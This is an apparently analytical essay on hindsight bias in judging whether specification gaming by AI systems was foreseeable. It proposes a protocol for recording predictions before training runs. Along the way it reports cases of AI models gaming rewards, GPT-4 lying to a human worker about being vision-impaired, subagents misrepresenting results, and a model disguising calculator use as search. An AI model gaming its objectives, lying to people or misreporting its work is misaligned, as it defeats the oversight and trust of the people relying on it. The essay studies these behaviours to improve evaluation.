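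A designer who notices an exploit and fixes it before training has no surprise to report. Collections of surprises therefore make designers look worse at foresight than they are. Suppose that 100 exploits would occur if nobody took precautions. Designers foresee and prevent 60 of these, half expect another 10, and are surprised by the remaining 30. If a collection includes only those 30, designers will seem to have foreseen nothing, although they at least partly foresaw 70 of the 100. The real proportions are unknown. The penalty in the hide-and-seek game is a rare published example of a precaution, and it was reported because it was part of an account of a different problem.

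Lehman and colleagues explain that authors of ordinary research papers usually report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others, and that reviewers often punish those who don't. Someone who reads only such papers will see few exploits, foreseen or not.

The individual stories make each exploit look easier to foresee because they are short and leave out most of what turned out not to matter. Readers of the shield story don't have to consider the other races, the agents' limited views or the dozens of actions available to some agents.

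Leaving out detail makes an outcome look more obvious when the story is meant to explain a failure, but it can make the outcome look stranger than it was when the story is meant to show off the machine. In a 2023 safety evaluation, the language model GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Dharna and colleagues point out that early press reports made it sound as if the model had come up with the whole plan. In fact, researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and typed in the model's messages, although the model came up with the lie itself. Knowing those details makes hiring the worker seem much more predictable.

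The selection of surprising cases distorts readers' view of how often designers foresee exploits, and the shortness of the stories distorts their view of how easy a particular exploit was to foresee. These errors don't cancel out. A reader can easily come to believe both that designers almost never foresee exploits and that they almost always should, which makes designers look careless.

### Remembering having been surprised

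Lehman and colleagues warn readers that hindsight bias may lead them to discount the surprise in the anecdotes, and ask them to give the original experimenters some leeway. They also say that experimenters are generally in a good position to report their own surprise objectively.

That is probably true at the time, but less so years later. Sims's falling creatures date from 1994, and the collection that describes them came out 24 years afterwards. Fischhoff and Beyth's participants forgot most of their surprises within six months. If designers are like them, some who were surprised at the time came to think they had half expected the result, and so never submitted a story.

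Designers may also remember more surprise than they felt. A story told at conferences for years may become more surprising as the teller learns what makes people laugh, and a designer may prefer to remember an exploit as something nobody could have expected. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but acknowledge that a survey would depend on self-reports just as the anecdotes do. They also mention measuring people's physiological signals while they work. Because memory could err in either direction, a designer's recollection of surprise is some evidence of what they expected, but it does not settle whether they or anyone else could have predicted the exploit.

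### Exploits that checking could have found

A critic of this caution could fairly reply that some exploits follow directly from the reward, and that designers could have found them in advance. The shield exploit, for example, breaks the same rule of reward shaping as the boat race, that a closed loop should earn nothing. Dharna and colleagues cite a 1999 paper on this problem, published 20 years before the StarCraft benchmark. A designer who applied the rule would have asked whether anything that earns reward can be undone and then done again, as damage to shields can.

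Another check is to work out what the simplest possible solution would score. In one of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes, a system called GenProg was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Trying an empty list would have taken a moment. Scoring a tall creature that stood still would have been just as quick and would have revealed Krcah's first problem.

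*SMAClite* (2023) explains that the StarCraft benchmark scales its rewards so that the total for a battle should lie between 0 and 20, but that regenerating health and shields can push it above 20. An alarm set at 20 could have caught some cases of reward farming during training even if nobody had foreseen the exploit, though it would have missed agents that stayed under the limit.

It is easy to choose the right check when one already knows the exploit, so these examples need some care. The case is strongest for checks that people had written down beforehand and that apply to many systems, such as looking for rewards that can be earned in a loop. Some exploits would escape any such check. In the video game NERO, evolved robots walked up vertical walls by wiggling, because of a little-known bug in the game engine that nobody would have been helped to predict by knowing the reward function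 perfectly.

A check also shows only that an exploit would be rewarded, not that the agent will find it. Whether the check is worth making depends on how much harm a failure would do. For a video game, it may be sensible to start training, watch what happens and fix any problems, since a bad run wastes little more than computing time.

Dharna and colleagues describe a learned controller that kept the plasma in a real fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This worked, but it put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team never to do it again. The physicists already knew that using the coils this way was a bad idea, but nobody had turned that knowledge into a constraint on the controller. Asking them in advance which coils were off limits could have prevented the problem.

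### The costs of inflated foresight

Believing one foresaw an exploit makes it harder to learn from it. Suppose a researcher's favourite theory gave an exploit a 10 percent chance and a rival theory gave it 20 percent. If the exploit occurs, it favours the rival by two to one. But if the researcher misremembers the favourite theory as giving it 60 percent, the same result seems to favour that theory by three to one. When a theory seems to have predicted every result, the researcher can't test it fairly and has no reason to look for a better one.

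People who overestimate how easily exploits can be foreseen may also test a system too little before deploying it. If exploits usually seem obvious from the reward function, reading it carefully will seem like enough. Dharna and colleagues instead recommend testing new objectives rigorously and not fully trusting them even then.

Researchers trained an agent on the dungeon game NetHack, where its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It succeeded in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts. The researchers found that it stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mould, and began to hallucinate. Hallucinating makes monsters appear to change shape at random, and eventually one beside the agent looked like the Oracle, which the reward function counted as success. Earlier algorithms tested on the game hadn't found this trick, so the environment had seemed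 safe. Someone reading the reward function would have noticed the problem only if they were also thinking about the effects of eating mould.

Hindsight bias also harms the designers. William Punch's team worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model to score each candidate. The search put all the atoms at the same point. Lehman and colleagues report that the physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and the team asked why the physicists' model had allowed it. The physicists corrected the model, the search broke a different physical law, and the collaboration ended. In hindsight, each side's complaint that the other should have caught the problem sounded reasonable.

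Dharna and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to blame whoever designed the reward function, but reply that most experienced researchers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. That expectation is a good reason to blame a designer who did no testing, but not to blame one who tested sensibly and missed a particular exploit. Unfair blame could also damage the record, because the collections depend on researchers willing to describe their failures under their own names.

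## Predictions recorded before the result

A prediction written down before a run stays the same afterwards, even if its author later misremembers it. Such records are rare for specification gaming. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report one of the few. They asked twelve collaborators what AI agents would do, then set the agents to work on real research questions.

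### What twelve people expected

The questions came from two unpublished machine-learning papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data has become unreliable. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling the model and separate computing power for experiments to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers and rejected both.

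The collaborators worked on AI research, evaluation or policy. They knew how the agents worked but not which research questions the agents would get. All twelve said whether they expected shortcuts, and eleven also said which of several other events they expected to find in the agents' logs for at least one paper.

| Expected event | People who expected it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
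| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Experiments too small to support their conclusions |
| A loop of errors the agent could not resolve | 9 of 11 | The agents got past every obstacle but one |
| P-hacking or selective reporting | 7 of 11 | No evidence of it |
| Fabricated or hallucinated results | 6 of 11 | Five incidents of hallucinated or misrepresented results, none in a final paper |
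| Misreporting or lying about an experiment | 4 of 11 | The same five incidents |
| A catastrophic action | 2 of 11 | None reported, though one agent saved an access token in its code repository |

Seven people, or 64 percent, expected p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the ones that look good. Someone who gave it a 55 percent chance and someone who gave it 95 percent would both have ticked the box, so the 64 percent doesn't measure how likely the group thought it was.

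The clearest mistake in the predictions was about engineering. The agents fixed rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The only obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran the agents, which the researchers patched.

### What counted as reward hacking

Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code that the agents committed, and found "no significant reward hacking", meaning that the agents had not hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. They were surprised that the agents tended to do the opposite, starting with more marketable claims and then dropping them in favour of negative results.

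The core team reports its surprise from memory. Its members did not answer their own survey, so the only recorded predictions are those of their collaborators.

Some collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. The agents had tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within hours and then written up the failures at length. The core team replied that, in this experiment, reward hacking would have meant deceiving the reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result.

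The verdict is the same under the broader definition of specification gaming. The agents' objective was to write a paper good enough to accept. They did poor work, but it didn't score well, as the AI reviewer in their own set-up never accepted a draft. They came closest to an exploit when they used outside AI reviewers. The most lenient of these recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that in their final reports as important context.

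Scoring the survey also requires some interpretation, because its questions were about particular events and didn't mention reward hacking by name. Respondents predicted what would appear in the logs, which showed five cases of a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for a smaller task) hallucinating or misrepresenting results. If the question is read literally, the six people who expected fabricated or hallucinated results were probably right. The same prediction about the final papers would have been wrong, because the main agent caught all five cases. The researchers had instructed it to check its subagents' work, which may be why it caught them.

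The result for p-hacking is debatable too. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, wrote that its results seemed clearly to come from post hoc choices, which some readers would call p-hacking. Some of the forecasters were also judges, since Africa had answered the survey and another respondent helped analyse the logs.

The evidence is also thin. Kirgis and colleagues ran agents five times, including two pilots and a check with a different model. If such agents misrepresented their results in 30 percent of runs, there would still be about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of seeing no misrepresentation in five runs. The agents knew that researchers were evaluating them, which may have improved their behaviour. The core team also say that they may have noticed failures more readily when these fitted their expectations, and that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement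 is imminent. It isn't obvious that this would lead them to overlook cheating, but the finding depends on their reading of the logs.

Agents often game other research tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests models by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. With each model running in its native agent software, GPT-5.4 hacked its reward in about 51 percent of the runs in one comparison and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 71 percent. The seven people who expected p-hacking may have understood what agents do when a shortcut is available but misjudged how often this task would offer one.

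### False alarms leave no story

Seven people predicted that the agents would cherry-pick their results, and those wrong predictions survive only because the researchers recorded them and published the counts. If the agents had cherry-picked, somebody would probably have told the story, and the seven could have pointed to their answers as proof of foresight. Without the survey, readers would have learned that two agents behaved fairly honestly and wrote bad papers. Some of the seven might now remember having expected that outcome.

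The general pattern is simple:

| | Gaming occurs | Gaming does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Someone predicted it | A story, with a warning that came true | Usually no story |
| Nobody predicted it | A story, with surprised designers | No story |

Collections of gaming cases include only the runs in which gaming occurred, so readers can't use them to tell a good forecaster from someone who always predicts gaming. Suppose two researchers make predictions about the same 50 training runs, 10 of which produce gaming. The first predicts gaming every time. The second predicts it in 12 runs and is right about 8 of them. The first researcher looks better on the 10 published cases, with 10 correct predictions against 8, but raised 40 false alarms across all 50 runs, while the second raised 4. The second researcher's warnings are much more useful to a designer deciding whether to delay a run, because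 two in three come true, compared with one in five of the first researcher's.

Someone has to look for gaming to learn that it did not occur. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well models design experiments, an AI auditor examined every submission for scores obtained in ways the task didn't permit. It flagged none of the official submissions from Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.0. People confirmed the submissions it did flag but apparently didn't check the ones it passed, so some hacks may have gone unnoticed. The paper gives no predictions made beforehand, so readers can't tell whether the result contradicted anyone's expectations.

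### A reward hack that was more common than predicted

Recorded predictions can also err in the other direction. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed that model's last reply from each, and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. Their prediction for each kind of misbehavior was the share of new replies that showed it. They froze these predictions before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved with real users, although they had updated the method after its release.

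The largest prediction error in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) concerned a reward hack called "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all the models studied, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

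OpenAI had already found this exploit in GPT-5.1, so nobody had to imagine it. The researchers also had the finished model and many real conversations. The prediction seems to have failed mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. If a prediction can be this far off with these advantages, a designer who has only a reward function to read will find it even harder to predict how common an exploit will be.

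Williams and colleagues had also preregistered the claim that their simulation would predict better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Without the preregistration, they could easily have reported only the kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where the simulation was more accurate for 8 of 11.

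The researchers also report that their method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. This claim deserves less weight because they already knew about the hack when they ran the test. An automated search has no memory for hindsight to distort, but the people who built it and judged its output knew what there was to find.

### Forecasts of exploits that researchers already know

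Other recent work predicts how a known exploit will develop. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained language models with tests that the models could pass dishonestly. In an arithmetic puzzle, for example, a model could rewrite the target number in its own solution file. The researchers ran a more resource-intensive check on some of the answers and penalised any hacks it caught. From the state of the model at the start of a run, they calculated whether training would, on balance, push it towards or away from hacking.

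This calculation correctly predicted whether hacking would die down in 33 of 39 runs. The team had preregistered 16 of the predictions, and 13 of those were right (81 percent). Of the other 23, 20 were right (87 percent). So the method did almost as well when nobody could adjust the prediction afterwards.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predicted the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts would be hacks. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and applied it to eight training plans for a larger one. Repeated runs of the same plan reach that point at different steps, so they compared the median step in the simulations with the median in real runs. The two differed by 11.3 percent on average. When they instead ran each plan five times and used those results as the forecast, the difference was 23.5 percent.

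They also found that a model's rate of hacking before training was an obvious but unreliable guide to how soon hacks would take over. Some models with a higher starting rate took much longer. Someone who learned only that one model started with a high rate and was soon full of hacks would probably think the starting rate made the outcome predictable.

Deng and colleagues write that their simulator confirmed some "gut feelings" that many researchers share, such as the feeling that hacking emerges sooner with more attempts per problem. They may be right, but they cite no record of these feelings, and people are less likely to mention a gut feeling that turned out wrong.

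In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of over 5,000 questions about whether training a model on a particular dataset would make a particular fault more common. The questions cover 16 faults, including reward hacking. In the test portion, the fault became more common in about 22 percent of cases, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right about 78 percent of the time.

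The forecasters were language models. The researchers measured how often each one gave a higher probability to a case where the fault had increased than to a case where it hadn't, which guessing would achieve half the time. Leading models with no special training scored between 48 and 65 percent, and a system trained on earlier cases scored 80 percent. These figures cover all the faults together, and the researchers measured each fault with multiple-choice questions. For instance, a model counted as more prone to reward hacking if it more often advised a student to pad a paper with irrelevant references, which is quite different from finding a loophole in a training environment.

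These three projects show that researchers can make useful forecasts of whether or when a familiar kind of gaming will spread, but none required anyone to name a previously unseen exploit. The boat in the lagoon posed a different problem, because its designers had not listed the lagoon as a possible exploit.

### How well researchers predict results

There is better evidence on how well people forecast research results in general. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave researchers pairs of ideas from published papers on language processing and asked which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained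 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and given a tool for finding related papers was right 64.4 percent of the time.

The researchers were right on 22 pairs and the trained system on 29, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers' true accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be between about 34 and 64 percent. The trained system's ability is better established, since it scored 77 percent on the full set of 1,585 pairs. The average researcher gave the same answer as the majority 75 percent of the time, which is far more agreement than their accuracy justified. Agreement among experts that an exploit was foreseeable may be equally poor evidence that it was.

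Wen and colleagues also took the best-scoring person on each topic and found that these people were right 60 percent of the time. They meant this as a ceiling on human performance, and it is a generous one because they chose the best scorers using the same 45 pairs, about nine per topic. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the best of them would score about 69 percent on average. The real participants tended to give the same answers, which lowers the expected best score, but 60 percent is still not evidence of special insight.

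Wen and colleagues measured forecasts of which method works better, not forecasts of gaming. Predicting an exploit could be easier, since a reward function sometimes contains an error that anyone can find by reading it. It could also be harder, because the study supplied both possible answers, while a designer has to think of the exploit first. AI systems have since improved at a related skill, choosing experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the best model reached the same result as the best human expert in less than half the computing time.

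### Designers at work

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) gives indirect evidence of what designers foresee when they write reward functions. It examined published work on self-driving cars. The designers behind eight publications described how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all had used trial and error. They wrote a function, trained the system, looked at what it did and adjusted the function until they were satisfied. A designer who works this way discovers exploits by watching them happen, and the published function does not record what the designer had expected.

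Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one gave a thorough account of the reward function and the other settings that define the task. For the other nine, they had to write to the authors. Someone judging years later whether a flaw was foreseeable may therefore be unable to find out exactly what information the designers had.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people, most of them graduate students with reinforcement learning experience, to design a reward function for a very simple task. An agent on a small grid had to spend as little time hungry as possible. Food and water were in different corners, and the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They had an hour, during which they could train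 agents and watch the results.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53 percent) submitted a reward function whose best strategy was not the intended one in at least some layouts of the grid. This was usually because they ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave each a matching number. Being hungry but not thirsty seemed better than being both, so it often got a positive reward. But a learning agent maximises its total reward over time, and it can collect a small positive reward forever by standing at the water and drinking. About 83 percent of the participants ranked the conditions this way, while only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up.

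One participant, P23, said while thinking aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would stay at the water collecting reward and never look for food. Yet the function P23 submitted gave 0.5 points per step for that same condition, 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −0.05 for being both.

Whether this function fails depends on the layout. Suppose the food is 3 steps from the water. A successful trip earns 0.5 for each of the 3 steps there, then 1 point per step for about 10 steps of eating before thirst returns, then −0.05 for each of the 3 steps back:

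(3 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 3 × 0.05) / 16 ≈ 0.71 points per step

That beats the 0.5 points per step for staying at the water. If the food is 9 steps away, the same calculation gives

(9 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 0.05) / 28 ≈ 0.50 points per step

and the agent would become thirsty before reaching the food on about 61 percent of trips, which makes the journey a losing bet. So the function works when the food and water are close together and fails when they are far apart.

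It is unclear whether P23 noticed the danger before or after settling on those numbers. If before, P23 had described the exploit correctly and still left it in, perhaps because the agents trained on easy layouts behaved well. A critic with only the recording would credit P23 with foresight, while a critic with only the reward function would say P23 had missed something obvious.

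## Measuring predictability with predictions made in advance

A note from P23, dated before any agents trained, would have shown whether the danger came to mind before or after P23 settled on the numbers. Most accounts of specification gaming include no such note, so people who want to judge the designers fairly have to correct for already knowing the result. Psychologists have tested several ways to help people do this, with modest success. Collecting judgments before anyone knows the result is more reliable. Training runs suit this method well because the designers decide when a run starts.

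### Arguing against the known outcome

The remedy for hindsight bias with the best record is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew the results of experiments to explain how each experiment could have had the opposite result. According to Munnich and colleagues, this reduced the bias but did not remove it. Chen and colleagues later repeated the experiment that showed the bias, but not the test of the remedy.

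Roese and Vohs describe a similar test by Arkes and colleagues (1988) with clinicians. The clinicians read about a patient's symptoms, considered competing diagnoses such as alcohol withdrawal and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which was correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than those who received no special instructions, though they still showed some.

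The usual explanation is that learning an outcome reminds people of the facts that fit it, and explaining a different outcome reminds them of some that don't. People apparently have to write the alternatives down. Gordon's (2014) survey of possible remedies, *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, concludes that listing alternatives helps but merely being asked to consider them does not.

Listing many ways an event could have turned out differently can make hindsight bias worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), gave 79 students Fischhoff's passage about the British and the Gurkas. They told most of the students who had won, though half of these reports were false, and had some of those students list two or ten ways the other side could have won. Students who had been told an outcome had to say what probability they would have given it if they hadn't been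 told.

| What students were told and asked to do | Average probability for the reported winner |
|---|---|
| No outcome, no list (probability for one of the two sides) | 48.3% |
| Outcome, no list | 58.2% |
| Outcome, list of two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Outcome, list of ten alternatives | 68.0% |

Asking students for ten other ways the war could have ended roughly doubled the hindsight gap, from about 10 points to about 20. Students found this hard and listed 8.8 alternatives on average. Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many alternatives. The benefit of listing two is less certain, because it lowered the average by only 4 points compared with listing none, and with about 20 students in each group this difference was not statistically significant. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for two or three alternatives at most.

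How people interpret the difficulty of listing alternatives seems to affect hindsight bias. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports experiments in which people listed 4 or 12 ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, whose answers tended to move the other way. Someone who has only read a paragraph about an exploit has good reason to attribute the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, since they have never seen the environment. Reminding them of this before they make a list might help.

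The kind of alternative people imagine probably matters too. Roese and Vohs report that imagining a different outcome tends to reduce hindsight bias, but that imagining a changed cause can increase it if the cause explains the real outcome well. Many people, if asked how the boat race could have gone differently, would say that OpenAI could have stopped rewarding the agent for hitting targets. This fix changes the cause and so draws attention to it. It may be better to ask what else the agent could have done with the same reward, such as finding a loop elsewhere on the course or never finding one.

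Gordon's survey found no benefit from several other remedies, including paying people for accuracy, telling them to try harder, holding them accountable and giving them feedback on earlier attempts. Group discussion did not help either, so members of a committee deciding whether an exploit was foreseeable may not correct one another's hindsight bias.

Gordon also suggests adapting a method that Kahneman and Tversky proposed for forecasts. The judge finds a class of similar cases, checks how often the outcome occurred in them, and moves their own estimate towards that rate. How far they move depends on how reliable such estimates have been. Suppose that agents gamed their objective in 6 of 40 similar runs, or 15 percent, and that a reader's own estimate for a new case is 60 percent. If such estimates deserve a quarter of the weight, the corrected figure is

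0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 15 ≈ 26 percent

Gordon expects this to work best where events are regular and well recorded. One can't calculate the 15 percent rate from collections of gaming stories, because they leave out the 34 runs without gaming.

### Judges who don't know the outcome

Researchers can ask people who don't know an outcome to predict it, instead of asking people who know it to ignore it. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise when they attacked. Gordon describes an exercise in which trainee intelligence officers in Israel receive reports very similar to those available before the attack, changed just enough to hide where they came from, and estimate how likely an attack is. Year after year, the trainees fail to predict the war, even though they have studied the 1973 failure as a warning.

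Gordon heard this from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps and gives no figures, so it is only an anecdote. Nor can the anecdote show that the original analysts did well, since the trainees may be making the same mistakes. But the exercise is a good model because it tests whether people can find the signal among the other reports, whereas someone who already knows about the attack can go straight to it.

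A researcher could disguise an exploit in a similar way by changing the setting of a game but keeping its layout and scoring rules. The boat race would be difficult to disguise because most AI researchers would recognise any game in which an agent goes round in circles collecting points, so lesser-known cases are more suitable. The outcome-blind judges should also receive the whole environment, not a summary by someone who knows the outcome.

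Hedden warns that blinding jurors and trying to remove their hindsight bias "may be a step in the wrong direction". If an outcome is evidence about what the designers' information supported, judges who never hear it are missing some of the evidence. This is a serious objection to permanently withholding the outcome from a jury, especially if the defendant knew things the jury can't see.

A study can avoid the problem by asking the same judges twice. They first give a probability and say how unsure of it they are, then learn the outcome and may revise their estimate. The study records both answers and uses the earlier formula for a justified revision to check whether the estimate changed more than the judges' stated uncertainty allowed. Hedden also argues that, over many cases, outcomes can teach people which ways of weighing evidence work best. This is another reason to record the first answers,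 because people who rely on memory may compare the outcomes with predictions they never made.

### Pre-registration and forecasts of results

A pre-registered study has a dated plan, usually deposited in an online archive, that states the hypothesis, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse the data. Readers can then tell a prediction from an explanation thought of afterwards.

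Munnich and colleagues registered the prediction that people who knew a study's real result would find it harder to explain how the study could have come out differently. In their first experiment, the people who knew the results found this easier for three of the four studies. A reader could easily invent an explanation for that, and without the registered plan, that explanation might have looked like the original hypothesis. The researchers also disclosed that they had replaced the sliders in their plan with five-point rating scales, the kind of change that pre-registration doesn't prevent but lets readers see.

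A registered plan records what the researchers intend to test, but it may not show what other people expect. In *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019), the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argue for routinely collecting forecasts of research results. People make these forecasts before they see the result and can decide that they knew it all along, so comparing the two shows how surprising the result was. Forecasts can also make a study that finds no effect more interesting, since it may contradict what most experts expected, and they can help researchers choose which experiments to run.

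A training run without gaming is also more interesting if most experts had predicted an exploit, much as most of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had expected p-hacking.

### A protocol for gaming

A team could measure the predictability of gaming in its own environment as follows.

1. Freeze the environment, the reward function, the learning algorithm and the length of training, and store an exact copy.
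2. Recruit judges who haven't seen an agent trained in the environment. Give them the code, the documentation and a fixed amount of time.
3. Ask each judge to write down the exploits they expect, without any prompting, and to give each one a probability.
4. Collect these answers, then give every judge the same list of possible exploits and ask for a probability for each.
5. Write down what will count as a match between a prediction and the agent's behaviour.
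6. Seal and date all the answers.
7. Train the agent, and check its behaviour for every exploit on the list and for any others.
8. Publish the hits, the misses and the false alarms.

Researchers have to freeze the learning algorithm as well as the environment, because a judge's prediction could be right for one algorithm and wrong for a stronger one.

The unprompted answers show whether judges thought of an exploit at all, as a designer must do to prevent it. The list shows how likely judges thought an exploit was once someone else had mentioned it. If no judge names an exploit unprompted but judges rate it 40 percent likely on the list, it was easy to believe but hard to think of. In that case, a good checklist might have helped the designers more than better judgment would.

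The organisers can build the list by combining the judges' ideas with their own. Any listed exploit that doesn't occur serves as a foil. If the agent uses an exploit that isn't on the list, the organisers record a miss. They can then write a second list that includes the real exploit among several foils and give it to new judges who haven't heard the result. These judges are still giving foresight judgments because they don't know which exploit occurred.

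Organisers who know the answer may give it away by describing the real exploit in more detail than the foils. To check for this, they can show the list to people who know nothing about the environment and ask them to pick the real exploit. With ten items, these people should be right about 10 percent of the time. If they are right much more often, the organisers need to rewrite the list.

The team can seal the predictions by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file that contains them, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Any change to the file would produce a different code, so the predictions can stay private until training ends and nobody can alter them undetected. Privacy also matters if the agent is a language model that can search its files or the internet, because it could use a list of possible exploits as instructions for cheating.

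Publishing only the successful predictions would not show how predictable specification gaming was. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a report on how people judge history, explains that people looking for a pattern tend to notice when two things happen together, such as a psychic's prediction and then a major event. They pay less attention to predictions that nothing followed and events that nobody predicted. In one of the report's examples, stock-market analysts used one pattern of price movements as a sign that prices would rise and another as a sign that they would stop rising, though the two patterns were essentially the same until the final change in price. Similarly, a feature of reward functions that seems to predict gaming could be just as common in environments where no gaming occurs.

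### A worked example

Suppose a team is about to train a simulated warehouse robot that earns a point each time a sensor detects a parcel arriving on a shelf. The list of possible exploits includes rocking a parcel back and forth across the sensor so that it counts repeatedly, and splitting a parcel open so that each piece counts. After training, the robot rocks the parcels and never splits them.

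The team has randomly divided its judges into three groups. The first group answers before the run. After the run, the team correctly tells the second group that the robot rocked the parcels, and falsely tells the third that the robot split them. Both of these groups must ignore what they were told and answer as they would have before training. The average answers are as follows.

| Group | Rocking (occurred) | Splitting (foil) |
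|---|---|---|
| Not told an outcome | 12% | 10% |
| Told that rocking occurred | 30% | 9% |
| Told that splitting occurred | 11% | 27% |

In this example, the outcome-blind judges give the real exploit a probability of 12 percent, and the informed judges give it 30 percent. Knowing the outcome raises the estimate by 18 points, roughly tripling the odds, even though the informed judges are trying to ignore it. Instructing people to ignore the outcome also failed in Fischhoff's experiments.

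The gap alone could mean that the informed judges had noticed a real clue in the environment that the others missed. The third group's estimates make this unlikely. These judges were falsely told that the robot had split parcels, and their estimate for splitting was 17 points higher than that of the outcome-blind judges. The false report raised the estimate almost as much as a true one did, so the increase does not reflect how predictable the exploit was.

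If splitting had risen by only 3 points, the result would be harder to interpret. The code might contain a clue to the rocking that people can recognise once somebody points it out. Or splitting might be a poor foil that judges found hard to believe even when told it had happened. Using several foils with outcome-blind ratings close to that of the real exploit would help separate these explanations.

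The similar rises don't show that the judges were irrational, since the third group had no reason to suspect a false report. The earlier formula justifies a rise from 12 to 30 percent if the judges' doubts had a standard deviation of about 15 points. For example, a judge might have thought it 90 percent likely that the facts supported a 7 percent chance of the exploit and 10 percent likely that they supported a 56 percent chance. But if the standard deviation was only 6 points, the formula would justify a rise of 3 points and leave the other 15 unexplained. The team should therefore ask the outcome-blind judges how unsure they are.

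In this example, the informed judges had to say what they would have thought before training, so even a reasonable revision would give the wrong answer. The best available evidence of what they would have thought is the 12 percent from similar people who didn't know the outcome. The team should use that number if it wants to decide whether to blame the designers.

Neither figure is necessarily the true probability that the robot would rock the parcels. The team could estimate that probability by training more robots from different random starting points. If 3 of 19 further robots rocked their parcels, the estimate would be about 16 percent, although with so few runs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 40 percent. Even this rough estimate is more than anyone can learn from a historical case such as the boat race, where readers usually hear about a single result.

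The number of judges also limits what the team can conclude. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study with 20 judges per group would detect an 18-point gap about four times in five. Detecting whether answers rose by 10 points more for the real exploit than for the foil would take about 125 judges per group. Few teams could recruit that many experts for one environment, so most would have to combine results from several environments.

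Lying to the third group is undesirable, and the organisers would have to tell its members the truth afterwards. They could sometimes avoid the lie by training two robots that find different exploits and telling each group about one of them. Both reports would then be true, but the team would no longer have an exploit that never occurred as a comparison, so it would test only whether hearing about a robot's exploit changes people's view of it.

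### Scoring the forecasts

The standard way to score a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a single forecast, it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The outcome-blind judges' forecast of 12 percent for the rocking gets

(0.12 − 1)² ≈ 0.77

That is a poor score, since someone who answers 50 percent to everything always gets 0.25. But the same judges' forecast of 10 percent for the splitting gets (0.10 − 0)², or 0.01. Even a good forecaster will sometimes score badly on a single event, because unlikely things happen, so the score is useful only as an average over many forecasts.

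The informed judges' 30 percent would score 0.49 for the rocking, which looks better than 0.77, but they don't deserve credit for the better score because they knew the result when they answered. When people grade their own predictions from memory, hindsight bias likewise makes the predictions look more accurate than they were.

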